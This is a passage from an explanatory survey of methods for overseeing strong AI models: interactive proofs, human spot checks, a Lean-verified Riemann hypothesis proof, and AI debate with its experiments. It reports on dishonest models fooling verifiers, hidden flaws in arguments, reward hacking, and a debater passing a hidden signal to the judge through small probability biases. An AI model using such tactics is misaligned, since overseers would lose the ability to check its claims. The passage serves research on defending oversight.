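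The verifier uses these replies to check that the record is a valid calculation, then compares a sample of the record's look-ups with the trusted source. An honest model always passes, while a dishonest one gets a false result accepted at most a third of the time, however much computing power it has. Repeating the check 20 times independently reduces that to about three in ten billion. The task still has to be robust, and the verifier has to process a full description of the calculation once in advance. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes anywhere that the verifier doesn't rewind.

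The table compares the main versions, leaving out constants and slowly growing factors. Here d is the number of levels at which look-ups depend on earlier answers.

| Protocol | Kind of task | Sound against | Look-ups by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, many rounds | Robust | Any prover | d/ε |
| Chen and colleagues, few rounds | Robust | Provers that can't break the cryptography | 1/ε |
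| Chen and colleagues, polynomial database | Any calculation that uses it | Provers that can't break the cryptography | 1 |
| Guan and colleagues, rewinding | Robust | Any prover the verifier can fully rewind | 1/ε |

Guan and colleagues also tested their protocol with a small image classifier as the trusted source, which predicts a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. The calculations used between 256 and about 67 million look-ups. The verifier typically needed about 76 look-ups, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. Verification became faster than repeating the whole calculation at about seven million look-ups, and took an eighth of the time at the largest size. In a second test, rewinding made the prover about twice as fast as a leading cryptographic system.

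These tests used calculations already written out step by step as circuits. To use the protocol on a strong model's advice about a contract, someone would first have to specify exactly how thousands of small judgements combine into a verdict. If the model reaches its verdict in some other way, it has no such calculation to prove.

### Checks that a person can carry out

People often have to judge a model's claim without a formal description of how the model reached it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) treats the person as a verifier who can make mistakes. The claim stays fixed throughout. In each round, the person picks a check, the model supplies the details, and the person carries it out. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. The person rejects the claim if a check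 fails or the rounds run out.

A check counts as evidence only if there is a known limit on how often a false claim passes it. Suppose that limit is β = 1/2. In a simple version of the rule, a score starts at 1, doubles with each pass, and drops to zero on a failure. The person accepts the claim if the score reaches 20 or more, which takes five passes in a row (2⁵ = 32). A false claim has at most an even chance of passing each check, so its expected score never rises above 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This bound holds even if the model adapts its replies to everything the person has asked.

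Freivalds' test for matrix multiplication is a check of this kind. Suppose a model outputs C as the product of two 100 by 100 matrices, A and B. Multiplying them directly takes a million multiplications. The verifier instead picks a random column r of zeros and ones, calculates A(Br) and Cr, and compares them, which takes about 30,000 steps. If one entry of C is wrong, it affects the comparison only when the matching entry of r is 1, so the test catches the error half the time. If more entries are wrong, the test still detects that C is wrong at least half the time.

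Spot checks on a conference schedule are much weaker. Zhang and colleagues describe an organiser who checks random requirements, such as whether a speaker has two talks at the same time. If the schedule violates one of 20 requirements, each random check has a 95% chance of missing the violation. The organiser would need 59 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, so checking all 20 requirements once would be better. Random checks save work only if a false claim fails many of them, which is why protocols that sample a model's work encode the record first.

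A longer review also gives the person more chances to wrongly fail an honest model. If the person wrongly fails 1% of good answers, a true claim passes five checks 95% of the time but 59 checks only 55%. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if the person can reach the threshold in time, the chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product of the chances that each round goes right.

The protocol has not been tested on people. In simulations on the GPQA and HLE science questions, a second language model acted as the verifier. For some pairs of models, but not others, the answers the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest. In two further tests, the first model was told to defend a wrong answer, and the verifier rejected most of these defences. These results are averages, and a dishonest model could look for the cases where the verifier is weakest.

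A verifier could also learn which questions to ask. Hammond and Adam-Day train neural networks as verifiers on examples with known answers. They distinguish a verifier that makes few errors on average from one that makes few errors even in the worst case, and safety requires the second. The training examples can't include cases where nobody knows that the accepted answer is wrong, which is the gap that Christiano and colleagues identified.

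### One bit and 17 million lines

A strong model needs only one bit to state that the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is true. To a mathematician who already thought it 95% likely, a "yes" would carry only 0.07 bits. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released far larger evidence, a proof found with Claude and written as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

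The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. The formal statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had already examined it carefully. Two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof.

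People had to read the short statement of the hypothesis and trust the checking programs, but they didn't have to trust Claude or read 17 million lines. Independent checkers in different programming languages made a shared bug unlikely. One checker took about 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

This arrangement also limits the model's influence. A 17-million-line text could contain almost any hidden message, and code in it could attack the computer that runs it. The Lean and Mathlib communities guarded against such an attack by running the checkers on an export of the proof that contains no executable code. A person who sees only the result receives one bit, "accepted" or "rejected", and a dishonest model can't obtain "accepted" for a false theorem unless the checkers or the statement are faulty. The model can therefore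 send many bits without gaining much power over the person, as long as a trusted program reads them.

The original proof was also longer than necessary. On November 25, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, roughly 220 times shorter than the original, and a more readable one of about 300,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the 76,000-line version proves the same five theorems and passed all the checks, including six proof checkers.

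Even so, mathematicians were certain of the result before they had an explanation of it. Torres (2026) writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks establish that the code proves the statement but don't explain the proof. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of several AI models. The November 22 version, which is 265 pages long, derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen simpler statements. It doesn't yet prove those statements, so for now readers who want the proofs have to go to the Lean code.

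## How little must a judge read when two models argue against each other?

Trusted programs could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but most arguments are in ordinary language, and an overseer rarely has time to read a long one. A second model can read the argument and show the overseer where it goes wrong. This is the idea behind debate, in which two models argue against each other and a judge (a person or a weaker model) decides who is right.

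### An opponent who points to the mistake

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using debate to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. Two models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. Only one model can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors.

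In one example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge prefers it. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or summers in Alaska. A full comparison would cover these too, but the debate follows a single line of argument that each side thinks it can win.

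The judge can also accept many claims without checking them. Irving and colleagues informally played a game in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see. Each debater could reveal only one pixel during the game. If Alice says that a certain spot is green, she doesn't need to reveal it. If Bob knew the claim was false, he could win by revealing that pixel, so the judge has a reason to believe Alice if he doesn't.

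The same approach works for calculations. Suppose Alice claims that there are 82,026 prime numbers below 2²⁰, when there are 82,025. To support her total, she says that 43,390 of them are in the lower half of the range and 38,636 in the upper half. At least one of those counts must be false. Bob disputes the upper count, Alice splits it in the same way, and after 20 splits they disagree about a single number. The judge tests whether that number is prime, instead of testing about a million numbers.

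Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their view, experiments have to settle whether this is true for each kind of question.

### Checking one gate in a million

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how much of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer that depends on an input of n bits. Alice argues for "no" and Bob for "yes", and the judge may look at any bits of the input or the debate, choosing each one after seeing the previous ones. The debate query complexity (DQC) is the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect so that the honest side can always win, whatever the other side does. Bits that Alice and Bob write count only if the judge inspects them.

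Their main method, cross-examination, starts from a circuit, which is a calculation made of gates that each combine two bits into one. An AND gate gives 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one is. With the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first AND gate in the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄) gives 1 and the second gives 0. The OR gate therefore gives 1, so the true answer is "yes".

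Alice wants the judge to believe that the result is 0, and she has to write down a value for every gate. If she writes 1 and 0 for the AND gates and 0 for the OR gate, Bob names the OR gate, because 1 OR 0 is 1. If she writes 0 for all three, the OR gate looks fine, but Bob names the first AND gate, because 1 AND 1 is 1. To see that Alice is wrong, the judge only needs to read which gate Bob named, the value Alice gave it and the values of its two inputs.

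Alice can't escape in a larger circuit either. The judge can look up the true input bits. If every gate followed correctly from its inputs, every value would be right, including the final result. A false result therefore means that at least one gate doesn't follow from its inputs, and Bob can name it. If Alice has been honest, whichever gate Bob names will pass the check. (If she writes 1 for the final result, Bob wins by pointing to it.)

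Naming one of s gates takes log₂ s bits, and checking it takes three more:

$$\mathrm{DQC}(f) \le \log_2 s + 3$$

For a circuit of 2²⁰ (about a million) gates, the judge reads at most 23 bits, while Alice writes more than a million. Doubling the circuit's size adds only one bit to what the judge reads.

In a debate, Bob searches for the error and tells the judge where to look. Without him, a judge who picks gates at random would have to check 950,000 out of a million for a 95% chance of finding the one that is wrong. Proofs from a single untrusted model avoid this problem by encoding the record so that any error shows up in many places.

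Another method works well when the circuit has few levels. Alice and Bob start at the final gate and work down to a single input bit. When Alice says that an AND gate gives 0, she has to point to an input that is 0. When Bob says that an OR gate gives 1, he has to point to an input that is 1. The judge reads one bit per level and then the input bit they reach, which decides the winner. With 20 levels, the judge reads 21 bits, 20 of them written by the debaters. With 1,000 levels, the judge would have to read 1,001 bits, so cross-examination is better for deep circuits.

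### Harder problems and the assumptions behind the proofs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also apply cross-examination to the judge's own work. Suppose a judge would normally have to read every message in a debate and do a long calculation to pick the winner. Alice can write out that calculation gate by gate, and Bob can name a gate she got wrong, so the judge has to check only that gate.

This extends an earlier result by Irving and colleagues about PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. They showed that a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE by watching a debate of reasonable length. With cross-examination, the judge doesn't have to read the whole debate, and the number of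 bits read is at most a fixed multiple of log n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the reverse is also true, so the two classes of problems are the same:

$$\mathrm{PSPACE/poly} = \{\, f : \mathrm{DQC}(f) \le O(\log n) \,\}$$

Here "/poly" means the judge may use a prepared table of reasonable size, which must be the same for all inputs of a given length.

The proof of the reverse relies on counting the positions a judge could read. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each after seeing the previous ones, can reach fewer than 2^ℓ positions across all possible debates. The debaters can skip any round that the judge would never read. If ℓ is a constant multiple of log n, the remaining debate has length polynomial in n, and a table of polynomial size can describe everything the judge does.

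The same count shows that the judge can't read much less than this. If the answer can depend on any of the n input bits, the judge must be able to read any one of them, which requires reading at least log₂ n bits in total. Deciding whether a million bits contain an even number of ones therefore requires reading at least 20 bits, and cross-examination does it with 23. Choosing at random which positions to read lowers the limit by at most three bits, even if the judge is allowed to be wrong a third of the time.

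Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for a million-bit input, the judge needs to read at most some multiple of 20 bits, where the multiple depends on the problem. They also write that around 20 bits are enough however complex the problem is, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. For example, if choosing the winner takes a circuit of n³ gates, where n is the input's length in bits, the limit is 3 × 20 + 3, or 63 bits. The true number could be lower, but it is very hard to prove that a particular problem needs many bits. A proof that a problem with easily checked answers needs log₂ n + 6 bits would also show that the problem needs a circuit of at least 8n gates, and the best lower bound proved so far for such a problem is about 5n.

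The proofs assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Alice can finish any calculation and Bob always finds a faulty gate if there is one. They also assume that everyone knows exactly how the judge decides, because Alice has to write that procedure out as a circuit, which nobody can do when the judge is a person reading an essay.

The judge must also check the named step correctly. This is easy for an AND gate, but in a debate about a contract the disputed step might be whether a clause is fair. A judge who gets 10% of such steps wrong could give the wrong verdict far more often than that, because a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards those steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list limited debaters, judges whose workings are unknown, and questions about human values as open problems.

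### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues used pictures. Two programs saw a handwritten digit that was hidden from the judge, a small image classifier. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns choosing single pixels to reveal from the digit's strokes, four or six in total out of the image's 784, and couldn't lie about them. The judge had already learned to recognise digits from pixels picked at random.

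| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, any wrong digit counts for the liar | Debate, the liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar name a digit first helped the judge most. The liar could no longer switch its claim from 8 to 3 when the pixels made an 8 unlikely, and the honest program could choose pixels that ruled out the digit the liar had named. The honest program scored a win only if it beat all nine possible lies about an image.

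In many of the successful lies, the dishonest program passed off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The honest program could have disproved an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules let it show only pixels from the strokes. True evidence can therefore mislead a judge when the opponent cannot show the evidence that would correct the mistake.

Both programs searched through thousands of possible continuations before each move and could test them on the judge. The theory assumes powerful debaters and a known judge, and this setup comes fairly close to that. Language models arguing in front of a person have neither advantage.

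### Arguing about a story the judge cannot read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with 19 people, including 12 students from a university debating team. Two debaters read a science-fiction story of about 27,700 characters and argued over a hard question with two possible answers. The judge couldn't read the story. Each debater could write 750 characters per round, including up to 250 characters of quotes that the software marked as genuine. The judge chose when to stop and lost a few points for each extra round.

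For comparison, they used a set-up called consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who has twice as much space per round and has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as this judge. A real model may be wrong less than half the time, though.

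Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. They saw 3.5% of the story in debates and 5.8% in consultancies. Debates took 2.7 rounds on average and consultancies took 4.0, so the paper describes debates as 68% of the length. But debaters wrote more per round, so the two were much closer in total length. The averages suggest about 3,600 characters per debate and 4,000 per consultancy.

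The researchers also calculated how many bits the judges gained about the right answer, based on how their stated probabilities changed. Judges gained 0.09 bits per round from debates, or about 0.24 in total, and 0.01 per round from consultancies. A judge who became certain of the right answer would have gained 1 bit. One who was right 84% of the time and always stated 84% confidence would have gained about 0.37 bits, so the debate judges lost about a third of that by misjudging how sure to be. They were too confident when they said they were more than 90% sure.

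When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate no longer helped. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of sessions with an adviser. GPT-4 often reused quotes, and it was bad at lying. When GPT-4, as an adviser, argued for the wrong answer, judges were still right 87% of the time, compared with 60% when a person did.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from GPT-4-Turbo by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive one. They used the same collection of stories and limited each transcript to three rounds and 900 words. The last column of the table shows how often judges were right when they saw only the question and the two answers.

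| Study | Debaters and advisers | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone adviser was. Greater skill helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one. A lone adviser arguing for the wrong answer has no opponent, so greater skill makes the adviser better at misleading the judge.

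Letting human judges ask the debaters questions made no difference to accuracy. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since a judge could have used questions to direct the debate towards whatever was unclear. The result is consistent with weaker models struggling to ask good questions, though the judges here were people.

Much of the benefit may come from the quotes. Kenton and colleagues note that, in Khan and colleagues' data, judges did better with the quotes alone than with both quotes and arguments. Without verified quotes, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell. Many real questions have no agreed source to quote from.

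Kenton and colleagues then tested debate on nine kinds of task, with weaker language models judging stronger ones. Debate beat consultancy overall, but consultancy is easy to beat when the adviser is wrong half the time. On tasks where the judge saw the same material as the debaters, such as maths and logic, debate gave little or no improvement over letting the judge answer alone. On tasks with an article, every judge did best by reading it.

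When the stronger model could choose which answer to defend, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice if an opponent argued against it than if they heard only one adviser. With an opponent, they were also somewhat less likely to accept a right choice, which is a drawback when the model is usually right.

The researchers read 12 logic debates that their best judge had got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, and in many cases the honest debater had already identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The debate had directed the judge to the faulty step, as cross-examination should, but the judge couldn't check the step correctly, and a shorter transcript wouldn't have fixed that.

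Most of these experiments had existing models debate, although the original proposal was to train models through debate. Two newer papers study such training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses tasks with verifiable answers to test whether a weaker judge rewards correct work more accurately after a debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains models on the verdicts of a fixed, weaker judge. It found that debate reduced reward hacking, where a model earns high scores from the judge without doing the task well.

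### Judges who already have an opinion

The human judges in Michael and colleagues' study knew nothing about the stories and nearly always started close to 50–50. But people often have strong views on real questions before they hear any argument. Irving and colleagues worried that a debater could win by telling judges what they already believe. They suggested using several judges, training them, or relying on debate only for questions that people judge well.

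*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 with two groups of judges, one with mainstream beliefs and one more sceptical. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, which helped both groups, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. When judges with mainstream beliefs were wrong both before and after, consultancy raised their confidence about twice as much as debate did.

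Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied a different prior belief, that an AI system is probably right. They told 192 people that a model was correct most of the time but not always, then had them question it about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This half was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Accepting the model's answer every time would have scored 75%.

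Reading both arguments helped when the model was wrong, but the overall benefit was small, partly because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. An overseer who mainly wants to catch rare, serious errors might still prefer to read both arguments.

In a second study, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong, including among those who received a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The freelancers were right about 74% of the time, while a small group who researched the questions without seeing an AI answer scored 73%. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took support for any part of GPT-4's answer as support for its conclusion.

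These people had plenty of time and could read as much as they liked, so letting them read more wouldn't have solved the problem. Having them read less wouldn't have solved it either, because someone who expects the model to be right can misjudge one disputed sentence as easily as a whole essay. One precaution is to hide which answer the model prefers until the judge has heard both sides, though judges may be able to guess.

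Replacing human judges with language models doesn't reliably help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that, in one set-up, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%, although that drop could be chance. An overseer would therefore need to test a judge on the relevant kind of question before relying on it.

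### Flaws that neither side can find

Cross-examination requires Bob to find the faulty step in Alice's argument. If his computing power is limited, he may know that her conclusion is false but be unable to find that step. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses prime numbers to show how a debater can know that a claim is false without being able to locate the error. A fast test can show that a large number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. She divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and says that none of the ranges contains one. Bob runs the test and knows that she is wrong, but he can't tell which range contains a factor. The judge could run the test too here, but many long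 arguments have no equivalent test.

Bob would need only ten bits to name one of 1,000 ranges, so the judge would have little to read. The obstacle is the computation Bob must do to choose the range. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this obstacle by assuming that Bob has unlimited computing power.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives a probability that each part of Alice's argument is correct, without having to name the flaw. Alice has to challenge one of his estimates. If she has hidden the flaw so well that she can't find it either, she can't tell which estimate is too high or too low, so hiding it gains her nothing. The honest debater can then win with about as much computation as the dishonest one. The guarantee applies only to arguments whose conclusions don't change when the probabilities of the parts shift slightly. A long proof in which every step has to be right doesn't meet that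 condition.

### Honest arguments with a second purpose

Even if the judge reaches the right verdict and every statement is true, a debater may have chosen its arguments to influence the judge about something else. Suppose a company asks whether a contract is legal, and any of ten true arguments would show that it is. Alice could win with the one that also makes a rival supplier look unreliable. Bob would have no false statement to expose, and the judge would reach the correct verdict but become prejudiced against the supplier.

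In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study a version of this in which Alice uses a debate to pass on information unrelated to the question. In their example, the debate follows a calculation with random steps. In each round, Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1, and Bob can object if she is wrong. The judge has to allow small errors because nobody can estimate these probabilities perfectly.

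Alice can use that tolerance to send a signal. Suppose each of a million steps has an even chance of giving a 1, and she reports 50.1% to signal one thing and 49.9% to signal another. The expected number of ones is then 501,000 or 499,000, with a standard deviation of about 500, so someone who counts the ones can tell which signal she sent about 98% of the time. In one version of the protocol, the judge allows errors of up to about 0.17 percentage points, so her error of 0.1 is too small to lose her the debate. Holland and colleagues show that the information per round grows with the square of the bias, and that the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

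A judge who reads only 23 bits can learn at most 23 bits, including anything in a hidden message, while one who reads a 900-word transcript could take in well over 1,000 bits. However, even one bit is enough to favour one of two suppliers.

Holland and colleagues propose that Bob also check groups of neighbouring rounds for a persistent bias in one direction. This reduces how much bias Alice can introduce undetected, but gives the judge more work. It works only against the kind of signalling they studied, and wouldn't stop her from choosing among ten true arguments about a contract.
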